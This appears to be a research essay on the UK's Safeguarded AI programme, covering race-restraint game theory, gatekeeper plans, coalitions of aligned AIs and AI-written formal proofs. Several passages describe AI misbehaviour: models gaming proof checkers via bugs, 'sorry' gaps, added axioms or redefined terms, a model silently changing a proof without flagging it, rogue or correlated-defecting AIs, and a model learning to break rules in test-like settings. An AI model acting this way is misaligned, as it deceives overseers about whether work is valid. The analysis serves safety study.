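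When T is 10 years and α0 is 16.9%, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the players think unrestricted AI has less than about a 34% chance of causing an accident. When T is 13 years and α0 is 6%, the threshold is about 47%, so that point on ARIA's chart is barely a stag hunt.

The next table gives the longest T, in years, for which restraint is still the best reply to restraint.

| Believed chance of an accident | α0 = 5% | α0 = 12% | α0 = 16.9% |
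|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.2 | 15.9 | 17.4 |
| 40% | 10.3 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

How many years of restraint someone would accept depends far more on how likely they think an accident is than on α0. Someone who puts the chance at 10% is extremely worried by the standards of any other industry, yet would accept only about two years.

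Dalrymple, who no longer thinks a deal to slow AI down is realistic, told The Cognitive Revolution that coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk was 50% or more. He now puts his own probability of doom below 5%. That figure covers several kinds of catastrophe in the world he expects, so it isn't exactly the accident probability in the game. But if players used 5% as the accident probability, the most restraint the plan could ask for would be less than a year.

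The number of years also depends on how safe the gatekeeper is. If an imperfect world model left restricted AI with a 20% chance of an accident instead of 0.6%, the longest restraint at the top right of the table would fall from 17.4 to 11.4 years.

Restraint becomes attractive at a different level of danger in the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round, and a company that is always unsafe eventually faces some maximum chance of losing everything. Two companies that are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two that are always unsafe can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of survival. Mutual safety therefore gives a higher expected score only if the maximum risk is above about 13%.

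In ARIA's game with a T of 10 and an α0 of 16.9%, mutual restraint is better than mutual racing even if the players expect no accidents, because players who race usually have a lot to lose to each other. If losers kept most of the value of AI, two players who expected few accidents would be content to race.

### Trusting a rival

Even in a stag hunt, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because racing is still the best reply to racing. Each player has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. With a T of 10 and an α0 of 16.9%, restraint is the better choice if that probability is at least 57%. At the 13-year point, the probability has to be at least 87%. A plan that takes three years longer and yields less along the way therefore requires much more trust between the players, even though both points fall in the same region of the chart.

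In the Future of Life Institute's January 2025 interview *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple explained that a company that understands the danger will still race if it thinks its rival doesn't, because it will expect the rival to race. The same can happen if it thinks the rival doubts that it understands. He thought the leaders of the top AI companies had common knowledge of the danger, but that many other decision-makers in companies and governments did not.

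Trust gets harder with more players. The race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has a version for more than two companies, but Dalrymple's game has only two players. As a rough extension of his game, suppose there are six developers and a single racer would spoil the others' restraint. Each developer then needs a 57% chance that all five rivals will hold back. If the rivals decide independently, each must hold back with a probability of about 89%.

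However, the single choice may make the game too pessimistic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which is one reason it disputes the usual view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In Dalrymple's game, neither player can influence the other. If a rival instead copied a player's choice at least 69% of the time, restraint would be the better choice in the 10-year plan even if both believed the chance of an accident was only 30%.

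Rivals can copy each other's restraint only if they can see it. Dalrymple proposed building a way to verify it into AI chips. A second processor beside the main one would check whether a computation complied with the agreed rules. If sensors detected tampering, millions of tiny fuses would burn out and disable the chip. He guessed that about 20 highly skilled engineers could combine the necessary technologies in 12 to 18 months. That might be enough to design the system, but the agreement would work only once most of the world's advanced AI chips contained it.

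### An interest rate and a limit in years

The limit of about 14 years also depends heavily on the discount rate. With a believed accident probability of 50% and an α0 of 5%, the limit would be about 74 years of restraint at a rate of 1%, but only four years at 20%, a rate an impatient investor might demand.

ARIA justified using the federal funds rate as a measure of how investors moving large amounts of capital value time, and also drew a chart using 1%. But central bankers change the federal funds rate to control inflation and employment. In 2021 it was around 0.1%, and at that rate the same formula would have allowed more than 700 years of restraint, even though people's willingness to wait for superintelligence didn't change that much between 2021 and 2024.

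In the January 2025 interview, Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that holding off on full superintelligence could be an equilibrium for about 12 years at a discount rate of around 5%, or much longer if people adopted the lower rates that some now use for climate change. At the time, he assumed that formally defined tasks covered 15% of the economy (α0). With that share and a 50% chance of an accident, the formula would allow nearly 17 years, so his figure leaves some margin. His figure is about right if the chance is 40%.

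*Against racing to AGI* tells readers to give little weight to the numbers in its payoff tables beyond their order, and the same advice applies here. The order of the payoffs is enough to show that shorter restraint and a greater fear of accidents favour cooperation, but the limit in years depends entirely on the numbers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on such dilemmas, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. The gatekeeper plan involves both, so which game the players are in depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

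### When the waiting starts

The game has no variable for when dangerous AI arrives. On ARIA's chart, T is the years of research and development needed, but in the formula it is the years for which players give up most of AI's value. The two numbers are equal only if AI worth restraining already exists when the research begins.

In practice, T has two parts. The first is the wait from when dangerous AI arrives until the gatekeeper is finished, which is zero if the gatekeeper is ready first. The second is the time people then spend using restricted AI to end the acute risk period.

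Suppose the gatekeeper will be ready at the start of 2032 and people need to use it for three years. If dangerous AI arrives at the start of 2028, the players have to hold back for seven years, and for the first four they have no gatekeeper and earn nothing from the AI. With an α0 of 12% in the last three years, restraint is the best reply to restraint only if they believe the chance of an accident is at least 30%. If dangerous AI arrives in 2032, they have to hold back for only three years, and that minimum falls to 14%. It is still 14% if dangerous AI arrives in 2050.

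The research schedule is the same in all three cases, so whether the plan looks like a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma can depend on a person's timeline. The earlier comparison of strategies assumed the same chance of adoption for every arrival date. But an early arrival also makes developers less likely to wait for the gatekeeper, so the case for components on a short timeline is stronger than that comparison suggested.

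Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that, if developers kept scaling up as usual, his median estimate was that a gatekeeper could contain AI for six or seven years after it became too dangerous to release. If that period began in 2028, it would end in 2034 or 2035, about when the seven years of restraint were due to end. Any delay to the gatekeeper would leave people trying to contain AI that was too capable for it. To avoid this, the players would have to stop making their AI more capable as well as keep it behind the gatekeeper, and rivals would have to be able to check both.

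## How the UK's Safeguarded AI programme changed course

ARIA designed its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, hoping that rivals would accept this kind of restraint. Two years later it had cancelled most of the work on a gatekeeper and was putting the money into verification tools and verified software. ARIA and Dalrymple have given different explanations for the change.

### The programme as ARIA planned it

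ARIA is a public research funder that, as ARIA (2025) puts it in a call for proposals, exists to "unlock technological breakthroughs". Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 with a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. It originally had three parts:

- Scaffolding. Mathematicians and programmers would create a language for world models, specifications and proofs, and the software to work with it.
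- Machine learning. A new organisation would adapt frontier AI to do the modelling and proving.
- Applications. Teams would try out the result on problems such as energy networks and clinical trials. In a notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, ARIA said it would use this part to demonstrate a "gatekeeper" workflow.

The machine-learning part would take nearly a third of the budget. In June 2025 ARIA invited applications for a single £18 million award. The winner would run a secure facility in which powerful AI stayed contained while it produced narrower AI applications with mathematical guarantees. ARIA wanted a UK non-profit with a board whose only mission was to ensure that decisions about the technology served humanity. Companies and universities couldn't host the work themselves, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security.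 They could, however, set up a separate non-profit. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders.

The schedule was tight. The theorists would deliver the full language in September 2026, the programmers would finish the software a year later, and the application teams would deliver products or pilots by the end of 2027. Even if every team met its deadline, the first gatekeepers would not come into use until then, on two to four narrow problems.

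### What ARIA cancelled and what it funded instead

Applications for the £18 million closed on 1 October 2025. In the interview ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple recalled that around the deadline he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer he would probably choose none of the applicants. The technology officer suggested stopping at once, which Dalrymple hadn't realised he could do. ARIA's chief executive agreed, and the £18 million went to the tools instead.

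Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled a second round of applications to physical systems such as power grids and chose cybersecurity as the new focus. The first-round teams could finish their projects. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, replaced him as director. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's tests of verified software in vehicles. Her arrival may have increased ARIA's interest in cybersecurity, but Dalrymple had proposed the verified firewall before she started.

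In May 2026 Ammann published a second thesis for the programme, which now has two parts, tooling and applications. For the tooling, ARIA wants one mathematical language in which engineers can combine differential equations, circuits, probabilities and neural networks. Ammann compares it to the relational model, the 1970 theory behind most modern databases. The software would be a kind of database in which many AI agents work in parallel and nobody can store a theorem without a proof that the checker accepts. Other teams are working on how people can audit specifications and how those affected by a system can help decide which risks are acceptable.

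For the applications, ARIA opened a £20 million call on 20 May. "Blue Teams", with about £2.5–3.5 million each, would build and verify security software, and a "Red Team" would try to break it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building, one week of attacks, and one week to review the results and choose a harder target. A team that started on the planned date of 1 September 2026 has time for eight cycles before the projects end in November 2027.

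The programme had planned to develop its own AI for this work, but it now pays teams to use AI developed by others. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann tells applicants to use whatever AI they can get. ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, which would total up to £1.6 million over eight cycles, or about half a typical grant.

The first round of applications closed on 1 July. ARIA had planned to fund three to six Blue Teams and one Red Team, but by October it was funding eight cybersecurity projects. These range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has since reopened the call to more Blue Teams. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, the next applicants were due to hear back by 30 November 2026. A team that starts in early 2027 will have time for about five cycles.

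### Four reasons for the change

ARIA has given four main reasons, and only some of them depend on when transformative AI will arrive.

| Stated reason | What ARIA changed | Would it apply if transformative AI were decades away? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frontier models would soon have the necessary skills | Cancelled the £18 million award and expanded the tools | Yes |
| The programme needed to have an impact sooner | Chose cybersecurity, where it can test products quickly | No |
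| Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely | Replaced the aim of consensus with one of making society more resilient | Mostly |
| Developers were making powerful dual-use AI openly available | Dropped the second round of physical applications | Yes |

In November, Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had each done better than he expected, and METR's measurements were consistent with this. A special team would therefore have spent two years developing skills that he thought ordinary models would soon have anyway. The choice was between two ways of getting the same skills, so someone who expected transformative AI in 2050 could have made the same decision. ARIA had foreseen this risk and had asked applicants to predict how much general AI progress would improve their results.

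But the award was for more than skills. Applicants had up to ten pages for technical questions and up to forty to explain how they would govern, fund and protect the new organisation. Better commercial AI models don't provide a secure facility or an independent board. The organisation was also supposed to take over the programme's software in 2027, and in May 2026 Ammann listed the long-term care of that software as an open question. The stated reason is therefore convincing for the research but much less so for the organisation.

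The need for a quick impact is the clearest example of a timeline changing the strategy. ARIA's old schedule called for products or pilots by the end of 2027. The Red Team's first attacks on verified software were due in October 2026 under the new schedule, more than a year earlier. These attacks test components, though, and installing the components will take longer.

ARIA's reason about international agreement is mainly political. The word "timely" makes it partly about timing, since an agreement reached after dangerous AI arrives is of little use. But if governments and companies were never going to agree, more time wouldn't have helped.

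ARIA had wanted the physical applications to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This approach reduces the danger only if people can't get the same AI without the safeguards. ARIA says rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. But developers decide who gets their AI, however capable it becomes, and a gatekeeper would be just as easy to avoid if they released equally dangerous AI in 2040.

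"Falsified" may also be too strong, because developers could restrict access to later models. Dalrymple himself told The Cognitive Revolution that the US and China could feasibly agree to let only vetted organisations use models at least as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5. Neither country would give up much, because they could still race each other. A gatekeeper would be more useful under such an agreement than if anybody could use those models directly.

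In the earlier comparison of strategies, the reasons about agreement and availability lower the chance that a gatekeeper is adopted, or the share of risk it removes if only some developers adopt it. They would have been reasons to rethink the programme even if AI had progressed slowly. If AI had progressed just as fast but governments had agreed to require gatekeepers, ARIA could still have cancelled the £18 million award, but it would have had a strong reason to keep the power-grid demonstrations. The speed of AI therefore explains the first cancellation and the hurry better than it explains the change of aim.

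The order of events fits this. In November 2025 ARIA said it still believed in the programme's vision and had changed only the path to it, but six months later the programme had a different aim.

### Dalrymple's account

In the summer of 2026 Dalrymple went further than ARIA. He told The Cognitive Revolution that, to stop people deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence, his method "would need to have been ready now". In 2022 he had estimated that it would be ready between 2027 and 2032. By his account, the approach was roughly on schedule but too late, because the deadline had moved earlier.

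He still thinks the approach is technically possible. He expects that people could contain a superintelligence for at least another 20 or 30 years if they could pause and use AI only where they could reliably audit the specifications. In January 2025 he had estimated six or seven years, but he was assuming that developers would keep scaling up, so he hasn't necessarily changed his mind about containment.

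Building the world model would still be an enormous job. Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists using AI to help audit a formal version of what science knows about the Earth. The result would let an AI prove statements such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%", and let people check the proof, but it wouldn't forecast the weather fifteen years ahead. The programme's £59 million could not have paid for this work, so even if ARIA had finished its tools on time, it would not have had a gatekeeper for general AI.

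Dalrymple considers joint restraint no longer viable, and he blames two developments. One is China's effort to make its own advanced chips, which Reuters reported at the end of 2025. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and export controls keep those machines out of China. Dalrymple says the effort ruins the case for slowing down together whether or not it succeeds, because China's leaders have enough reason to think it will. A country that expects to make its own chips has less reason to accept limits on its AI. It could also make chips without the tamper-proof monitors that Dalrymple once proposed for enforcing an agreement.

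Companies and governments have also come to see AI as less risky since about 2024. Dalrymple thinks some of them would now rather race than have everyone slow down, which is a deadlock in ARIA's game. He thinks a serious warning of a different kind from people misusing AI could still change their minds, but he doesn't expect one.

He therefore gives more weight to politics than he did when he explained the pivot for ARIA in a November 2025 interview. The accounts are compatible, since cancelling the award and giving up hope of restraint were separate decisions. But a reader who saw only that interview would overestimate how much the speed of AI progress contributed to the whole change.

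### Proofs as a way for AIs to cooperate

Dalrymple now expects both rogue AIs and many aligned ones. His new plan is for the aligned AIs to form a coalition that stops the rogue ones from causing a catastrophe, and he wants the programme's tools to help the coalition's members prove things to each other.

Suppose one AI sends another a program that repairs a flaw in a water company's control system. If the program comes with a proof that it keeps the pumps within safe limits and sends no data outside the company, the second AI can run a small proof checker and install the program without having to trust the first.

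Ammann's thesis describes some practical difficulties with passing proofs between organisations. It can be hard to know that a proof is about this program and not a similar one, a problem Dickson had also raised, and the sender may want to keep the program's details private. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might help, but ARIA says that adapting such methods to problems of this size needs more research.

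A proof about a program also proves nothing about its author. A rogue AI could send a perfectly safe program while doing harm elsewhere, and two rogue AIs could use proofs to trade with each other. Dalrymple's answer is that "every good AI is good in the same way", while each rogue AI is rogue in its own way, so the good ones will find it easier to work together. This is plausible, but parties with different goals often make deals. Proofs would make cooperation easier for everyone, and the aligned AIs would gain an advantage mainly if there were more of them or they controlled more resources.

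He also relies on coalitions to deal with AIs that are only mostly reliable. In his example, 20 AIs work together and each has a one in a thousand chance of defecting on any given day. If they defect independently, the chance that a majority does so on the same day is less than one in a billion billion billion. But if all 20 share a hidden flaw that makes them defect together, the chance that they all defect is one in a thousand each day, or about 31% over a year.

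The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked about this problem. Dalrymple replied that giving the AIs different system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's character, is probably enough, and that using models from different companies would add protection. The second measure seems much more important, because copies of one model share the same training even if their instructions differ, and he admits that training can leave a flaw in all of them. For example, he thinks Anthropic has accidentally taught Claude that it may break the rules in anything that looks like a test.

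The coalition would also need to build defences. Dalrymple thinks verified software is the most urgent because most of the ways a rogue AI could attack today are through computers. For biological attacks, he suggests building automated factories to produce protective masks in huge numbers, with a proof that the robots make masks and can't make drones. This industrial-scale component strategy avoids the hardest part of the dispute between Ammann and Dickson because nobody would have to prove which genetic sequences are dangerous.

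### Growing more hopeful as time ran out

Dalrymple's probability of doom has fallen from between 70% and 80% in 2022 to below 5% despite faster AI progress, according to the episode's introduction, which Fable 5 wrote.

Since GPT-2 in 2019, he has questioned new language models to see whether they were becoming wise. He says the answer was no until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both released in the first half of 2025. He also cites experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code began to praise Hitler. He concludes that a model's good and bad traits are linked, so training it to be honest or helpful should improve its character in general. A badly aligned model would then misbehave in ways that customers notice, giving companies a commercial reason to fix it.

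This is weak support for such a large change in probability. The insecure-code experiments also show that a little narrow training can corrupt a whole model. Dalrymple says he "can't even transfer" the evidence from his conversations with models to other people. Another good objection, from the AI-written introduction, is that a model that only imitated what wise-sounding people approve of would give the same answers.

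Labenz said that within two years an AI might do three months' work from one instruction, with perhaps a one in a thousand chance of actively betraying its user along the way. Dalrymple agreed with the forecast and proposed the coalition as the remedy. Relying on the coalition makes it even more important that the AIs fail independently.

The models that first impressed him came out before ARIA invited applications for the £18 million award, when he was still pursuing the original plan. This is some evidence that he didn't become hopeful just because his plan had failed. But he was recalling his impressions a year later, when he had good reason to want an alternative.

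Dalrymple's short timeline ruled out his old plan, but he chose the new one mainly because he was optimistic about alignment. Someone who shared his views on the timeline and China, but still put the chance of doom at 70%, couldn't count on a large supply of aligned AIs. They might campaign for a halt despite the poor odds, or try to build a weaker gatekeeper quickly.

### What survives of the original aim

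Work on the mathematical theory has continued almost as before. The June 2025 schedule called for the full modelling language in September 2026, and Dalrymple said in the summer that a document of several hundred pages on the theory would appear that month. He still expected some useful tools by the end of 2027, including Kolm, an early-stage proof database that will be able to exchange results with Lean. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that some theory grants have ended and others remain active, including Alessandro Abate's Oxford project on certifying AI agents.

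ARIA has also kept several of the gatekeeper's parts. Its tools should still be able to express a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and to verify a controller together with its monitor and backup. Physical systems remain among the later applications, and ARIA is considering another funding call in 2027. This work will give a better start to anyone who decides to build a gatekeeper in the 2030s.

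Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, have stayed closer to its original purpose. Bengio is still developing his guardrail, and in November 2025 Tegmark still wanted to use verified programs instead of powerful networks. Both have changed their methods since 2024, but neither relies on most AI turning out to be aligned.

ARIA is more cautious about alignment than Dalrymple. Ammann acknowledges that even with a proof checker, AI's usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable it is. She lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that frontier models "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". If they don't, people will need somewhere to contain them, but ARIA cancelled the award that included the secure facility it wanted for that purpose.

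## How far AI can now write the proofs

Dalrymple cancelled the £18 million award because he expected ordinary frontier models to learn the necessary skills without a special team. Progress in mathematics over the following year supported his expectation. By November 2026, AI had written a machine-checked proof, about a million lines long, that settled part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carried a $1 million prize. But firewalls and gatekeepers need proofs about software, and the public evidence that AI can write these is more modest and comes mostly from short programs.

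### The propose-and-check loop

An AI that writes proofs usually works in a loop with a proof checker. Suppose the task is to prove that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². The model might first try plain algebra. The checker returns an error, because algebra alone can't handle a sum of unknown length.

The model then tries induction, which means proving the claim for *n* = 0 and showing that if it holds for any *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1. The checker accepts this plan and returns two smaller goals. The first is 0 = 0. The second holds because adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². The checker accepts both steps, so the proof is complete.

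Developers can then add the accepted proof to the model's training data. In an early experiment in 2022, OpenAI collected mathematical statements of varying difficulty, without proofs, and had a model attempt them. At first it could prove only a few. OpenAI retrained it on the new proofs it found and had it try again. After eight rounds, it proved 41.2% of a set of problems at the level of high-school olympiads, compared with a previous record of 29.3%.

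The loop works even with a very unreliable model. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing a valid proof, and the checker discards the failures. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues use formal proofs in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* because unreliability limits the value of language models to mathematicians.

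People don't need to trust the model's motives either. An AI with hidden goals could withhold a proof or waste time, but it couldn't get a false theorem accepted if the checker is sound and people choose the statement themselves. A gatekeeper's builders could therefore use proofs from the same AI they want to contain.

### How a worthless proof gets accepted

Repeated attempts become dangerous if the checker has a bug. Suppose one in 10,000 attempts to prove a false statement exploits the bug. After 5,000 attempts, there is a 39% chance that the checker has accepted at least one invalid proof. Training can make this worse, because it rewards whatever the checker accepts. A model that finds the bug by accident may learn to exploit it regularly.

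Most ways to get a worthless proof accepted don't require a bug. Lean's keyword "sorry" marks a gap to fill in later, and a file with such gaps still compiles. A model can also add whatever it couldn't prove as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Or it can change a definition, for example by making "safe" mean "is a program", so that every program is provably safe.

A developer who blogs as gasstationmanager warns in *Updates* (2026) that newcomers to Lean may trust an AI's proof as soon as it compiles. The developer recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and using the tools SafeVerify and Comparator to check the proofs against them. The developer also runs a registry where human experts can sign off on the statements. A second, independently written checker would also help, since the two are unlikely to share a bug. But none of these precautions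 can fix a weak specification, such as the one an insulin pump could meet by never delivering insulin.

### From olympiad problems to Millennium problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, was a milestone for this method. It wrote its proofs in Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, reaching the silver-medal standard, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) recounts. A year later, OpenAI announced that a general language model had solved five of that year's six problems without Lean or any other tool. Former medallists had to grade its answers, whereas a computer can check a Lean proof.

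Researchers soon applied AI to unsolved problems. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems where, it said, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model had generated the arguments and its staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. All ten results came with Lean proofs, and Quartz reported that none contained a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

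Experts then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, according to Scientific American. A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that it is new or important.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations that describe how fluids move. Its model had apparently proved that a solution to these equations can "blow up", or stop being smooth, after a finite time. According to company figures collected in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), about ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a second model produced a Lean version in another 17 hours.

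The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). One of the Lean proofs is of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to find even slightly better approximate answers than present methods give. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked towards the same result, thought the manuscript read like the work of someone on psychedelics. Apparently nobody had yet understood the proof, but Aaronson was "pretty sure" it was right because it had a Lean certificate.

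Many of the other manuscripts are less certain. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it. Proof checkers are designed to catch this kind of mistake. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, in some cases repairing the proofs.

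Outsiders have confirmed only a little of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs without Lean versions. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

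The results with Lean proofs deserve much more trust than those without. It would be wrong to distrust all AI mathematics because of the withdrawals, or to trust the whole release because of the Lean proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified results first.

### Accepting a proof that nobody understands

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve some logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size, whatever method a computer uses. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI released a Lean proof, and a group including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, will examine it. Another result extends the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs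 to rotate, to any number of dimensions.

The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve the Millennium problem, mathematicians must prove that the theory is mathematically consistent and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part. It convened five outside physicists, who said they were satisfied on 10 November, just over two weeks after the announcement.

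The physicists had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language. OpenAI had not released that document, but the committee published the Lean code.

People read the statement carefully and left the proof to the checker, which is close to how a gatekeeper's reviewers would have to work. This precedent is encouraging, but experts had publicly stated the problem the committee considered years earlier. Nobody has written an official statement of what it means for an AI to run a power grid safely. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even longer, but the hypothesis is also famous and fairly short to state.

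A Lean proof can still mislead people who assume that it shows the proof in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the simple theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid proof, but it had replaced the wrong factors with the right ones, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without flagging the change. Someone who saw only that the Lean version compiled might think the original argument was correct.

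They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One step in OpenAI's paper bounds a function by using four extra derivatives, or rates of change, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere the Lean version uses a substantially different argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

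Bastounis and his co-authors also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Their claim covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often AI mistranslates a typical one. A mistranslation is a serious problem for mathematicians, who want to learn from the paper. It matters less for a firewall, because the engineers can install the exact program the theorem is about and ignore any English explanation. They still have to be sure that the theorem states the property they want.

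### Faster, and sometimes cheaper

The published costs vary widely. Willison (2026) believed OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten August results, but noted that nobody knew how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The average result in the October release used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

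The Navier–Stokes effort produced 130 billion tokens, the pieces of text a language model generates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that they would have cost a customer about $22 million. That would pay for 88 person-years of skilled work, assuming $250,000 a year per person, which is more than four times the labour that went into verifying seL4. Most hard problems won't need so many tokens, but AI proofs can be expensive.

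Much of that money paid for discovering the argument. A component engineer usually has a working program and an idea of why it works, so the cost of turning a known argument into a formal proof matters more. In *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, Thakker (2026) compares the 17 hours that OpenAI's model needed with a traditional estimate that a person takes 40 hours to formalise one textbook page, and concludes that the cost has fallen about ten-thousandfold.

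The two figures aren't comparable, because the 40 hours are labour on one page and the 17 hours are the time an AI system took to formalise a whole paper. OpenAI's paper has at least 96 pages, so at 40 hours a page a person would need at least 3,840 hours, or a little over two working years. Finishing in 17 hours is a large gain for anyone on a short timeline. But the company's totals don't include the cost of those 17 hours, so it's unclear whether the price fell by a similar factor.

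Proof length gives another rough comparison. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, the million-line Yang–Mills proof would have taken people 100 person-years. AI may write longer proofs than people would, and lines in different proof languages aren't equivalent, so AI could have saved considerably less than 100 person-years of work. Even a tenth of that would matter to a team that hopes to finish a component before 2028.

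### Short programs from finished specifications

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), whose co-authors include Max Tegmark, tests AI on 12,504 software tasks in three languages. In vericoding, a person supplies a formal specification and the AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The name plays on "vibe coding", in which the user describes a program in ordinary language and accepts code that may contain bugs.

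| Language | Tasks | Success rate of off-the-shelf models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny passes much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, so the model often needs to supply only a few hints. Verus also uses a solver, but the program must satisfy Rust's memory rules as well. In Lean, the model has to write more of the proof itself.

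The tasks also differ between languages, so the overall rates are hard to compare. On problems from a smaller collection called Verina, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 76% of the time in Dafny and 31% in Verus, so the language seems to matter a lot. This is a drawback for anyone securing real systems, because far more critical software is written in Rust than in Dafny, and even more in C.

GPT-5 did no better when it also received a plain-language description. Its success rate on the Verina problems fell to 69% in Dafny and 22% in Verus. A precise specification may already contain everything useful in the description.

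Models were improving quickly even then. On another set of 4,006 Lean tasks, GPT-5 solved 38%, while the next-best model solved 13%. On DafnyBench, an older test, the best success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% with newer models, and almost 97% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. All these figures come from models available in 2025. Given AI's progress in mathematics in 2026, the best current models would probably do much better.

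DafnyBench is easier than vericoding because the program already exists. The model gets the program with hints removed from its proof, and has to restore enough of them for the verifier to accept the program. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that the test doesn't fully cover repairing a bad specification or building proofs across a whole code repository. Engineers need to do both on a real project.

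### Larger programs

An 82% success rate can be very useful if people can finish the remaining proofs, but nearly useless otherwise. Suppose a firewall has 50 functions, and AI has an independent 82% chance of verifying each one. The chance that it verifies all 50 is only about one in 20,000. On average, it would leave nine unverified, which the checker would identify so that people could work on them. At the 27% success rate for Lean, people would have to finish 36 or 37 on average.

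The failures won't be independent, and the nine functions the AI fails to verify are likely to be the hardest. Proofs about a large program also depend on shared invariants, such as seL4's rule that no two objects in memory overlap. If a proof of one function requires a new invariant, every other function has to preserve it, so the AI may have to redo proofs that the checker had accepted, and a benchmark of separate functions doesn't test for this.

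Galois and Math, Inc.'s attempt to verify the 1,200 lines of WireGuard's handshake is more informative than a further gain of a few points on a benchmark. The engineers can start their specification from an existing protocol.

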